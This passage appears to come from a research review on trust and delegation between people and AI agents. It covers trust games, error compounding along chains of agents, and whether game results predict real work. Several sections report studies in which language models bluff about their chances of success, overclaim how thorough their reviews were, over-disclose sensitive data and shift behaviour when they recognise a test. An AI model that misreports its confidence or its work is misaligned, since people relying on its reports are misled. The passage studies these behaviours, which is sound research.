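In the experiments above, participants either decided for themselves or handed over the decision. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three ways of using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently, so trades could benefit both sides. Every group played one game with each kind of help:

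- An **adviser** suggested a move, which the player could change.
- A **coach** commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A **delegate** made the move, and the player couldn't change it.

Players could decline the AI's help on any turn. The others never knew who had used it, so they could not react to a partner's use of AI.

Groups without AI achieved about 54% of the maximum possible gain from trade. Groups with a delegate achieved about eight percentage points more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). Groups with an adviser or a coach didn't clearly do better than groups without AI. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so differences between participants could have affected the comparison.

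Players still preferred the adviser. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the delegate did better because people filter out good advice. Players changed 29% of the adviser's suggested offers, and more often shrank the trade than enlarged it. Only 31% revised their offer after hearing from the coach. But this doesn't explain the whole pattern. Other players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers with an adviser as with a delegate, and those offers were almost as valuable. The offers that players made without help differed more, and were better in the delegate games. Stronger players may have been more likely to decline the delegate and trade for themselves. An experiment that randomly forced some players to delegate could test this.

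### What might reconcile these findings?

The broadest comparison so far is a preregistered programme by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, planned for 3,200 participants in four games. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre behind the study, has announced the first results but no figures. Delegation led to more generous choices in the dictator game, but less cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the *snowdrift game*, in which each player wants the other to do a shared job but would rather do it alone than leave it undone.

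A reduced fear of betrayal doesn't easily explain these results. Delegation helped only in the dictator game, where the recipient can't betray anyone. In the other three games, the best choice depends on what the other player will do. People who delegate may expect less cooperation from the other player, as Dvorak and colleagues' participants did when they faced ChatGPT. This explanation can't be tested until the researchers report what participants expected.

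Studies may disagree partly because participants instructed their agents in different ways. In the 2022 collective-risk experiment, the success rate was almost the same whether participants chose a ready-made agent or programmed one, so who writes the rule may not matter much. Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that how explicit the rule is matters more. Both collective-risk experiments required explicit rules about how much to contribute, which may have encouraged cooperation. Participants could not simply set an agent to "maximize profit" and let it work out how. Terrucha and Köbis's programme includes agents that follow rules, goals, training data or written prompts, so it could show whether vague instructions reduce cooperation as well as honesty.

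Cooperation also depends on what the other side knows. Dvorak and colleagues tested whether it matters that people know a machine is deciding, which is different from knowing the machine's rule. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes Erlei's experiment on markets where sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need, as with car repairs. Buyers trusted language models less than human experts when they couldn't see the model's objective. When the objective was visible, well-meaning experts who delegated to a model could outcompete selfish ones. This is what we would expect from the readable program in the trust game, and it suggests that disclosing the machine's rule could offset some of the distrust that comes from disclosing that a machine is deciding.

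Finally, a rule is only a commitment if the agent follows it. The collective-risk agents couldn't depart from their rules, but a language model can misread an instruction or refuse it. Köbis and colleagues showed that refusal can be useful, since human agents refused much of the cheating that the models carried out. There is less evidence on how cooperation changes when agents might not follow their instructions. In the trust game above, suppose a trustee's agent has a visible instruction to share and follows it 90% of the time. Trusting it earns an average of 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 8 = 14.3 points, compared with 10 for not trusting it, so even an imperfect commitment can be enough. But a trustor that can read the instruction still doesn't know the odds unless it knows how often the agent follows it.

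## What happens when one AI agent delegates to another?

Researchers have done little to measure whether AI agents gain by delegating to one another, but they know more about the risks. Small error rates add up along a chain of agents, and an agent paid for each job has a reason to overstate its chance of success.

### Choosing who does the job

Tomašev and colleagues describe four options for an AI agent with a task:

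- do the task itself
- give it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows
- give it to another agent it has already come to trust
- try an agent it has never worked with

The purchasing agent's sub-agent might be a translation program that its own company runs. The trusted agent might be an outside translator that has translated 90% of past contracts correctly.

An agent that delegates a task has to find a delegate, agree terms and check the result. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a "complexity floor", below which an agent should do the task itself. For example, an agent that can translate a clause for 20 cents shouldn't spend 50 cents finding another agent to do it.

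Trying a newcomer can save money even when it is less reliable on average than the trusted agent. Suppose the newcomer is equally likely to be right 98% of the time or 70% of the time, which averages 84%. With the earlier costs, using its translation unchecked costs $4.80 on average, compared with $3 for the trusted translator, so the purchasing agent should use the trusted translator for a single contract. If five contracts are enough to find out how good the newcomer is, the trial costs an extra $9 on average. A newcomer that is right 98% of the time then saves $2.40 on every later contract. Since there is an even chance of this, the average saving is $1.20 per contract, and the trial is worthwhile if at least eight more contracts will follow.

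To match trust to ability, Tomašev and colleagues propose separating reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's work, from trust, which each delegator sets privately for the task at hand. A translator with an excellent reputation might still not meet the requirements of a very large contract. A delegator would give an agent it trusted little strict limits, such as a cap on the value of its transactions, and relax them as the agent proved reliable. It would also update its estimates during a job and could switch to another delegate partway through.

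An agent can manipulate its reputation by accepting only easy jobs to build a perfect record, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest credentials for specific skills, such as legal translation, signed by parties with grounds to vouch for them. Gradually raising the limit on what an agent is trusted with doesn't stop a dishonest agent from behaving well until the limit is high and then abusing it.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on research about human organizations and existing software to propose this framework, but they don't test whether agents that follow it delegate better than those that don't.

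### Errors along a chain

A delegate may pass part of its job to another agent. The translator might use one agent to read the scanned contract and others to translate it, check the legal terms, convert the prices and write a summary. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

The steps may not be independent, because all five agents could run on the same model. Suppose this model gets each step right either 99% or 80% of the time, and the purchasing agent considers the two rates equally likely. The chain then succeeds 95% of the time at the higher rate and 33% at the lower, for an average of 64%. Raising the average rate for a single step (89.5%) to the fifth power would wrongly give 57%.

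A chain of five independent steps that each succeed 91.4% of the time also has a 64% chance of success. A delegator that knew only this average would treat the two chains alike, but they behave very differently after the first job:

| Chance of success | Every step known to be 91.4% reliable | All steps 99% or all steps 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| First job | 64% | 64% |
| Next job after one success | 64% | 79% |
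| Next job after one failure | 64% | 37% |
| At least one of two attempts at a job | 87% | 77% |

When the steps share an unknown rate, each result is strong evidence about the next, so a second attempt helps less. The first attempt probably failed because the model is poor at this kind of work, so the second is likely to fail too. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that failures become more correlated when agents delegate to too narrow a range of other agents.

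The difference also affects how much the purchasing agent should pay to test a chain. Suppose a failed chain costs the agent $30 and doing all five steps itself costs $12. Relying on either chain costs $10.80 on average, slightly less than doing the work itself. With the shared unknown rate, however, the chain costs an average of $1.50 in the good case and $20.20 in the bad case. If the agent knew which case it faced, it would use the chain only in the good case, and its average cost would fall to about $6.70. It should therefore pay up to about $4.10 for this information. Testing the other chain would waste money because there is nothing to find out.

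Even this calculation assumes that the good and bad cases are equally likely. A purchasing agent that knows nothing about how likely each case is can conclude only that the chance of success is between 33% and 95%.

Checks between steps can stop errors from adding up. If a check caught and corrected 90% of the errors at each step, a chain of five independent steps, each 95% reliable, would succeed 97.5% of the time instead of 77%. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a task until somebody can verify every piece. Without checks, splitting a task can make it more likely to fail, since ten such steps would all succeed only 60% of the time.

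The purchasing agent often can't make these checks itself, because it has a contract with the translator but not with the agents the translator uses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the agent it hired and sign a report on the result. The purchasing agent would then rely on the translator's ability to check others as well as its ability to translate. Both abilities may fail together if the translator and its helpers run on the same model, because the translator may overlook the mistakes they tend to make. Checks that catch half the errors would raise the chain's success rate to only 88%.

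A chain can also fail even when every agent follows its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current models comply with most requests that don't violate a firm rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through every agent below. They propose that agents question a request that is permitted but ambiguous in its context. An agent that did this too often would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

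### When the delegate reports its own confidence

A delegator could avoid some of these failures by asking the delegate how likely it is to succeed. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model what happens when the delegate has a reason to lie. A human user and an AI agent play two rounds, each with a new task:

1. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it. In the researchers' experiments, it succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.
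2. The agent reports high or low confidence.
3. The user pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself. Doing it herself takes more effort but always succeeds.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded and updates her opinion of it. If she doesn't, she never learns how it would have done.

An honest agent reports high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones. A strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees over the two rounds, and it collects the fee even when it fails. A more able agent finds more tasks easy, but the user doesn't know how able her agent is or whether it is honest or strategic.

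A user with *conditional trust* delegates only after the agent gives a high report, while a user with *blind trust* delegates regardless of the report. Whether each kind of trust is possible depends on the chance *a* that a task is easy for the agent and the chance *h* that the agent is honest.

Suppose the user trusts conditionally in the last round, when the agent has no reputation left to protect. Every strategic agent then reports high confidence, so a high report comes either from an agent with an easy task or from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. Conditional trust makes sense if easy tasks outnumber bluffs by a large enough factor:

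[*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [1/(1 − *h*)] ≥ *K*

The required factor *K* depends on the stakes. In the experiments, the user gains by delegating if the agent's chance of success is above 60%, so *K* is (0.60 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.60) = 1.8.

Blind trust requires that delegating is worthwhile even after a low report. The agent must be able, and low reports must not be too informative:

[*a*/(1 − *a*)] × min[1, (1 − *h*)/*h*] ≥ *K*

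Here are some examples with *K* = 1.8:

| Chance the task is easy | Chance the agent is honest | Conditional trust | Blind trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | No (1.43) | No (1.00) |
| 50% | 50% | Yes (2.00) | No (1.00) |
| 75% | 50% | Yes (6.00) | Yes (3.00) |
| 75% | 90% | Yes (30.00) | No (0.33) |

Blind trust is impossible when the agent is very likely to be honest, because an honest agent's low report means the task is hard and the user should do it herself. Even when blind trust is possible, it requires strategic agents to send enough low reports about easy tasks. They lose nothing by doing so if the user delegates anyway, but they also gain nothing.

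Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents don't report honestly in equilibrium, even in the first round, when they still have a reputation to protect. If they did, a high report would always mean an easy task, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then give a high report on a hard task without harming its reputation.

A good reputation can make an agent bluff more often. When the user delegates only after high reports and a single failure would lose the agent her trust, a patient strategic agent bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. The more honest and able she believes the agent to be, the more often it bluffs, because she is more willing to forgive a failure. Once its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task.

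### Do language models bluff?

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. In the situations where the theory predicts constant bluffing, it bluffed about 72% of the time. It seems to have bluffed less than predicted partly because it underestimated its chance of getting the job. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, when the true chance was 100%.

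The model knew the odds here, so it could not have bluffed by mistake. In a further test, it had to judge its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Its confidence reports were also less useful inside the game for telling right answers from wrong ones. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

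Using the bluffing rates from the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, she would recover less than a third of this loss, because she would discount the high reports but still couldn't tell which were true.

### Does this apply when the delegator is an AI agent?

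Much of the model carries over, because the formulas don't require a human user. In the experiments, the "user" was a program that followed the rules of probability exactly. The purchasing agent could compare the same costs, discount a translator's high reports to allow for likely bluffs, and expect to learn nothing from the jobs it keeps for itself.

The model also assumes that the user never fails when she does the task herself, but an AI delegator might. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of success at which delegating is worthwhile falls from 60% to 50%, and *K* falls from 1.8 to 1. If half the tasks are easy for the delegate, the delegator can then trust conditionally even if it is sure that the delegate is strategic. A less capable agent therefore has good reason to trust others more readily, provided it knows how likely it is to fail.

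The model also assumes that the user updates her beliefs correctly after each result. Language models may not do this, since Qwen responded unevenly to bad records in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

A stranger's honesty and ability are also harder to estimate than the model suggests, because it assumes the user starts with a definite probability for each. If half the tasks are easy and the purchasing agent can only place the translator's chance of being honest between 30% and 70%, conditional trust is justified over most of that range but not at the low end. Whether the agent delegates then depends on its attitude to ambiguity.

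Finally, the model leaves out the option of checking the work, which would let a purchasing agent delegate even when it doubts a high report.

### What the delegate gets to see

A delegate usually needs information to do its job, so the delegator risks disclosing too much as well as having the task fail. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, using 1,488 interactions between pairs of agents across 19 scenarios and four language models. One agent held sensitive information and the other asked for help with a task. In one scenario, the second agent needed only a team's total pay to plan a budget, but the first might also disclose names and individual salaries.

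The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high. In their main set-up, the first agent disclosed more than the task required in about a tenth of interactions at low trust and about half at high trust. The increase varied a lot between models, and there was none in some scenarios.

These results are best read as evidence of what happens when developers relax an agent's rules for trusted partners. They don't show that agents become careless as they learn to trust a partner, because the agents didn't form the trust themselves. The trust setting was also designed to control how strictly the first agent refused requests and how much detail it gave, so some increase in disclosure was built in.

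Xu and colleagues also claim that higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks. But the success rates they report for one model, Llama 3 8B, are the same as its disclosure rates, so it is unclear whether the agents gained anything in return for the extra exposure.

Two defences reduced disclosure at high trust by a fifth to a half. One split the sensitive information among several agents, and the other added a guardian agent to oversee what the first agent disclosed. Tomašev and colleagues propose a related rule for chains, that an agent passing on part of a task should pass on only the access rights needed for that part. A translator could then give its price-conversion agent the price list without the rest of the contract.

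### When agents choose their delegates

Few experiments let an AI agent decide whom to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model hand one arithmetic question per round to either of two other agents, for 50 rounds. One agent was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The researchers didn't tell the model these rates, but they showed it each agent's record so far. They ran the experiment 30 times with each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

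All three models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to whichever agent it has tried less. The algorithm usually found the better agent and mostly stayed with it.

This behaviour could arise if a model tries each agent once and then always picks the one with the higher success rate. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better agent fails its first question and the worse one succeeds. The model then picks the worse agent every time, because that agent's success rate can never fall to zero, while the better agent's stays at zero because it never gets another question.

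The mistake did not do much harm here. An agent that always used the worse delegate would get 25 of the 50 questions right on average, compared with 30 for one that always used the better delegate. The two delegates were also hard to tell apart. Even if the model had given each of them 25 questions, the worse one would have scored higher about a fifth of the time. The models' error was to stop comparing the delegates so early, not just to end up with the wrong one. A purchasing agent with the same habit might reject a good translator because of one early mistake.

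Choi and colleagues also tested agents that could consult one another and revise their answers. A program that encouraged agents to consult less-tested peers improved their results. Telling the models to balance trying new peers with relying on good ones often worked worse than choosing peers at random.

None of this shows whether delegating was a good idea, because the model in the two-agent experiment couldn't answer the questions itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares delegating with working alone. In 1,200 runs with six models, it required half the agents to use sub-agents and prohibited the other half from using them. The agents that delegated read more of the material they had to review. But when their reviews were incomplete, their reports were still misleading, so anyone relying on them could overestimate how thorough the reviews were.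 Because the agents were told whether to delegate, the results don't show whether agents delegate at the right times.

*History Matters* (2026) sets up a game in which three agents of differing skill can each do a task or delegate it. The less skilled agents do simple tasks at lower cost, and the rewards account for the cost of each choice. A researcher could compare the agents' total reward with what it would be if they could not delegate.

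A limited search found no published figure for how the freedom to delegate changes the agents' joint payoff. Studies that record only the delegator's payoff could miss part of the effect. Suppose a purchasing agent can translate a contract itself for $6 or pay $1 to a translator that is right 82% of the time. Using and checking the translator's work costs the purchasing agent $6.08 on average, including the fee, so it saves 8 cents by translating the contract itself. But the fee only moves money from one agent to the other. If the translation costs the translator almost nothing to produce, delegating would cost the two agents about $5.08 together, which is 92 cents less than if the purchasing agent did the work itself.

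## Do trust games predict what AI agents do outside the game?

In experiments with people, the amount a trustee returns has predicted behavior outside the game better than the amount a trustor sends. There is much less evidence on AI agents. One comparison found that methods of building trust between language models can raise one measure of trust while barely changing or even lowering another.

### Evidence from people

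In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues surveyed Harvard undergraduates and had them play a trust game three or four weeks later. The trustor could send up to $15, which the experimenters doubled. Trustors who said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than those who said you can't be too careful, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten of the survey's twelve measures of trusting attitudes, including this one, did not predict the amount sent. The two that did predict it asked specifically about strangers. Trustors who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent about $2.21 more than those who agreed.

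Trustees who gave more trusting answers to the standard survey questions returned more of the money, with a correlation of 0.34. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people judge others by themselves, so trustworthy people expect others to be trustworthy.

Trustors' past behaviour predicted the amount they sent somewhat better than their opinions did. An index of how often they lent money or possessions and left their doors unlocked had a correlation of 0.22 with that amount. The researchers also asked each student how much money they would accept instead of an "envelope drop", in which an experimenter would leave an envelope in a public place, addressed to the student and containing $10. A student who expects strangers to post the envelope should value the drop highly. These valuations had a correlation of only 0.16 with the amount sent, so the two tests shared less than 3% of their variation.

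Part of the problem was that 71% of trustors sent all $15, so the game couldn't show which of them were the most trusting. The sample was also small. With about 93 trustors, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.20 to be statistically significant. *Measuring trust* (Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the results using the same procedure. But *Trusting the trust game*, which used a representative sample of 1,052 people in the UK, found that play in the trust game predicted answers to the standard survey question. Play and survey answers are probably linked, but weakly.

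Real decisions are a better test than survey answers. In *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, Karlan (2005) ran a trust game with 397 pairs of people from a lending programme for poor women in Peru, then looked at their loans and savings a year later. Each player had three coins, worth roughly half a day's income, and the experimenters doubled whatever the trustor sent.

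Trustees who returned more coins were less likely to default on their loans, by about 7 percentage points for those who returned half rather than a quarter. This link didn't clearly depend on whether the two players belonged to the same lending group, so fear of later revenge from the other player probably doesn't explain it.

Trustors who sent more, however, saved less. Those who sent all three coins were also about 14 percentage points more likely to leave the programme because of default or discipline than those who sent none. If sending money measures trust, trustors who sent more should have saved more, because each group lent its members' savings to other members. Karlan concludes that the amount sent partly measures a willingness to gamble. Sending lost money on average, with a trustor who sent one coin getting back 0.89 of a coin, and trustors often said "Voy a jugar" ("I am going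 to play") as they handed over their coins. But gambling can't fully explain the amounts sent, because trustors sent more to partners who lived nearby or attended the same small church.

Other games have similar problems. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) compared people's choices in several games with their behavior in the field and their own reports of past behavior. In the published version, they conclude that the games do "a poor job" of explaining either.

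### Are games still useful if they predict poorly?

A trustor in a laboratory makes one unfamiliar decision about a small sum of money. At work, the same person may know the colleague, have a contract and expect to deal with them again. If these things determine most of what people do at work, a game without them will be a poor guide to how people behave there.

But random variation could also hide a real relationship. Suppose people's underlying willingness to trust in a game has a correlation of 0.6 with their willingness to trust at work, but half the variation in each measurement is due to chance. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. If researchers could measure each person 20 times in both settings and average the results, chance would account for about 5% of the variation, and the correlation would rise to 0.57. People would get bored or change their strategy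 after so many games, but researchers can avoid this with a language model by starting each game in a new conversation.

Games can also help researchers test what causes trust, even if they don't predict who will trust more outside them. In the Peruvian experiment, trustors relied more on people who lived near them. Living nearby may also make people more willing to lend to each other, even if the most trusting player isn't the most generous lender.

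A company choosing the most cautious of five models as its purchasing agent would need a game that ranks them in the same order as real work does. If the company wanted to know whether a translator's published record makes an agent check less, the record would only need to have a similar effect in the game and in real work.

### Do different measures of trust agree for language models?

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl and colleagues tried to build trust between models and then measured it in several ways. In July 2025 they tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, always using the same model as trustor and trustee.

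They used three methods to build trust:

- **Conversation.** The trustee made small talk with the trustor, with each sending three messages. In some versions, the researchers told the trustee to use humour, pay compliments or show empathy.
- **A prewritten history.** The researchers gave the trustor a scripted chat as if it had already taken part in it. In one script, the two models were planning a podcast together.
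- **Instructions.** The researchers described the relationship in the trustor's instructions, for example by telling it that it trusted the other model deeply. They tried this with and without a conversation.

They then compared the trustor's answers with those it gave in a new conversation without any trust-building.

The first measure was an 18-question survey adapted from one that psychologists use with couples. It covered whether the other model was dependable and predictable, and whether the trustor had faith in it. After a conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini gave the other model much higher scores for faith, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the higher scores mostly reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the other party.

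For the second measure, they wrote 12 investment games and ran each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000, making 36 prompts. Trust-building mostly raised Gemini's investments, hardly changed GPT-4o's, and lowered DeepSeek's when the budget was large.

The third measure was how easily the trustee could persuade the trustor. The questions included 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of two political figures. The trustee argued against the trustor's usual answer to each question, and the researchers recorded whether the trustor changed its mind. They used the same argument for a given question in every condition, so better arguments couldn't explain differences between conditions. Every method of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade.

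The researchers ranked all 24 versions of the three methods by how much they raised each measure, then compared the rankings. Measures of the same kind gave similar rankings, so versions that raised investments with a small budget also tended to raise them with a large one. Between different kinds of measure, the correlations ranged from weak to strongly negative. For example, combining a conversation with instructions raised persuasion the most but investment the least. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models how much they trust each other may be deceptive.

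### How strong is this evidence?

Some scores had little room to rise. These are the models' average scores before any trust-building, where 100% is the most trusting answer:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, $10 budget | 79.2% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Investment, $1,000 budget | 79.2% | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| Investment, $100,000 budget | 70.8% | 33.3% | 75.0% |
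| Persuasion, contentious questions | 36.3% | 77.6% | 59.9% |
| Persuasion, political figures | 23.3% | 60.9% | 32.0% |

Ceiling effects can make two measures of trust appear to disagree when one has less room to rise. Gemini's investments started lowest and responded most to trust-building. On contentious questions, it already changed its answer 78% of the time without trust-building, and the methods affected it less. Starting scores may also explain some of the fall in DeepSeek's investments. If a model already invests everything in a game, it can only change its answer by investing less, which counts as a loss of trust.

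The investment score is also a mixed measure, because many of the games don't require trust:

| What the trustor can do | Prompts | Does it require trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the trustee money that the trustee may pay back with a gain | 15 | Yes |
| Give the trustee money with no mention of paying it back | 6 | No |
| Invest in a project that doubles the money or multiplies it by five, then splits it equally | 6 | No |
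| Cooperate, work together or match the other's investment | 9 | Partly |

In the project that multiplies the money by five, each dollar the trustor invests earns it $2.50 whatever the other model does, so even a selfish trustor that expected nothing from the other model should invest everything. A higher investment score could therefore reflect generosity or better arithmetic rather than trust.

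The other two measures have weaknesses too. One survey item combines "Am I not very predictable?" with a question about whether people can always be certain how the speaker will act. The researchers count agreement as distrust, but agreeing with the second part would express trust. Some of the increase in persuasion may come from the instructions, one of which described the trustor as "open to persuasion". The instructions can't explain all of it, because the conversations and scripts also made the models easier to persuade, and they contained no such instruction.

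Finally, the correlations compare only 24 versions, many of them similar to each other. They also compare ways of building trust rather than models, so they show only that what raises investment may not raise persuasion, not that a model that invests a lot is hard to persuade. The study gives good reason not to treat one score as a general measure of a model's trust, but weaker evidence that the different kinds of trust conflict.

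### What could make a game misleading for a model?

A language model may have been trained on descriptions of the investment game, which papers and textbooks have covered for three decades. It could therefore reproduce what people usually do without taking the payoffs into account. GPT-4.1 may have done this when it predicted trustees' returns in Yan and colleagues' study, and so may the models that chose between urns in Bini and colleagues' study.

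A researcher could test whether a model is recalling the usual answer by changing the game so that answer no longer makes sense. For example, the researcher could halve the money the trustor sends instead of tripling it. A trustor who sends $6 can then get back at most $3, so sending loses money even if the other player is completely trustworthy. A model that still sent half its money might be repeating the usual answer, although it could also be very generous.

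Small changes to a prompt can change the result. After Long and Teplica revised their prompts for the second study, the effect of telling a model that it was playing against itself reversed direction in 14 of the 36 combinations of model and instructions. For example, when both players were told to be selfish, Llama 4 Maverick contributed 1.96 points more in the first study if it was told that it was playing against itself, but 0.47 points less in the second. Long and Teplica changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning all at once, so we can't tell which changes mattered.

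An emotional prompt can have an even larger effect. In experiments by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B normally switched from a sure payment to a gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. When they prompted it to act afraid, it almost never gambled. When they prompted it to act angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure payment.

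Some models' preferences may be too unstable for a trust score to measure. Tak and colleagues tested whether models' choices were consistent, for example whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models that answered without reasoning first often failed such tests. If a model's choices are inconsistent, its score may reflect the particular questions it received more than the model itself.

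Models lose nothing when they trust badly in a game played with imaginary money, whereas a person in a laboratory game can go home with less. When Buyl and colleagues raised the imaginary budget from $10 to $100,000, GPT-4o's average investment score before trust-building fell only from 79% to 71%, and DeepSeek's was 75% at both budgets. A person risking $100,000 of their own savings would have much more reason to be careful. Gemini's score fell more, from 58% to 33%, so some models do respond to large imaginary stakes.

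This problem may be less serious, because the purchasing agent doesn't spend its own money either and is supposed to protect the manufacturer's. The more important difference is that a bad decision in the game harms nobody, and a model may recognize this. Researchers could have the model risk something it needs for its task, as in Chen's escape game, though those losses were also part of a game.

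A model may recognize that it is being tested and respond to the experimenter instead of the other player. In Long and Teplica's first study, Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally referred to a "human" who had repeated the rules, and once inferred that this person wanted it to reconsider its strategy. Its opponent was another AI agent, so it was interpreting the researchers' prompt. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a model reasons that a gamble has the better average payoff, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear.

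These examples show that a model can adjust its behaviour to what it thinks somebody wants, but not how often models recognize a trust game as a test, or whether recognizing it makes them send more or less money. A model might send more to appear cooperative, or less because it thinks the game tests sound reasoning.

**Written reasoning.** The reasons a model gives may not be what caused its choice. Long and Teplica had another model rate how cooperative the players' written reasoning was, to compare the ratings with the players' contributions. They had lost the individual ratings, so they could compare only the averages for each round. These averages can move together even if the reasoning explains few individual choices. For example, both will fall if models contribute less towards the end of a game and also write more about protecting their points.

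If a model's explanation for sending $5 is a lack of information about the other player, the experimenter can test that explanation by supplying that player's record and seeing whether the amount changes.

**Repeated samples.** Counting repeated answers from one model as separate participants can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose the average amount a model sends varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $2, and repeated answers to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of $1. The standard error of the model's average across all wordings depends on how the researcher divides up 100 answers:

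- 100 answers to one wording: √(2²/1 + 1²/100) ≈ $2.00
- 5 answers to each of 20 wordings: √(2²/20 + 1²/100) ≈ $0.46

A researcher who looked only at the variation between the 100 answers to one wording would report a standard error of 10 cents, but the true standard error is about $2. Long and Teplica ran 100 games per combination of instructions, and their results still changed considerably when they revised the prompts.

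Testing more wordings would show how the model behaves across them, but a claim about language models in general requires testing several models, preferably from different developers.

### What can researchers do with models that they can't do with people?

Cox's method of separating trust from generosity is hard to use on one person, because playing the first game may affect how they play the second. With an AI model, a researcher can run the two games in separate conversations, so neither affects the other. The difference between the model's choices in the two games then measures that model's trust.

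Researchers can also control what a model remembers, as Chen did with memoryless copies. Buyl and colleagues wrote both sides of an earlier conversation and presented the trustor's lines to the model as its own. A human participant would know they had never said those things.

These controls make it easier to identify what caused a change in behaviour. A researcher can give two copies of a purchasing agent the same contract and instructions but change one entry in the translator's record from a success to a failure. If the researcher repeats this often enough to rule out chance, any difference in how often the copies check the translator's work must come from that entry. With two people, the difference could also come from other things, such as their experience or mood.

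Researchers can also easily create thousands of versions of a game, which helps with several of the problems above. They can vary the wording, replace familiar payoffs and describe the game as a purchase or a software project. If the result holds across all these versions, it probably doesn't depend on one memorized example or an unusual phrase.

Researchers can replicate a study exactly only while the same version of the model is available. Buyl and colleagues reported the dated versions they used and published their data, so others can check the analysis even after a developer withdraws a model. But replicating a result exactly or testing many prompts doesn't show that a model behaves the same way outside the game.

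### How could researchers compare games with real work?

The most direct test would be to give the same models a trust game and a real job, then compare how much they rely on a counterpart in each. None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison. Buyl and colleagues look for a harmful effect of trust outside an investment game, but their persuasion test measures changes of opinion about politicians, which may differ from willingness to accept another agent's work.

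A coding agent, for example, could receive a program from another agent and decide whether to test it before using it. A research agent could receive a summary and decide whether to open the original paper. A trading agent could accept another agent's price estimate or pay for a second one. In each case, the researcher would record how often the agent used the work without checking it.

The game and the job should require the same level of reliability. The purchasing agent needs 83% reliability before it uses an unchecked translation. To match that, the researcher could change Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game so that the trustor gets 10 points for refusing, 12 for trusting a trustee that shares, and 0 for trusting one that doesn't. Trusting then breaks even when the probability of sharing is 10/12, or about 83%.

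Skill could distort the comparison too. An agent that programs well may skip the tests because it can see the code is correct, not because it trusts the agent that wrote it. To avoid this, the researcher could use errors that no model can find by reading the code but any model can find by running a test.

It would also take many models to show that a game ranks them correctly. The correlation between models' results in the game and on the job would have to be above 0.75 to be statistically significant with seven models, or above 0.44 with 20. Models from the same developer are often similar, so even 20 might provide less evidence than 20 independent models would.

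Researchers might find it easier to study one model in detail, varying the counterpart's record both in the game and at work. Suppose an agent starts to trust a counterpart in the game once its record reaches 80% success, but uses its code without testing it only when the record reaches 95%. The agent would then look less cautious in the game than it is at work. If other models showed a similar gap of 15 percentage points, researchers could correct for it, but if the gap varied from 5 points for one model to 40 for another, they would have to test each model on the job.
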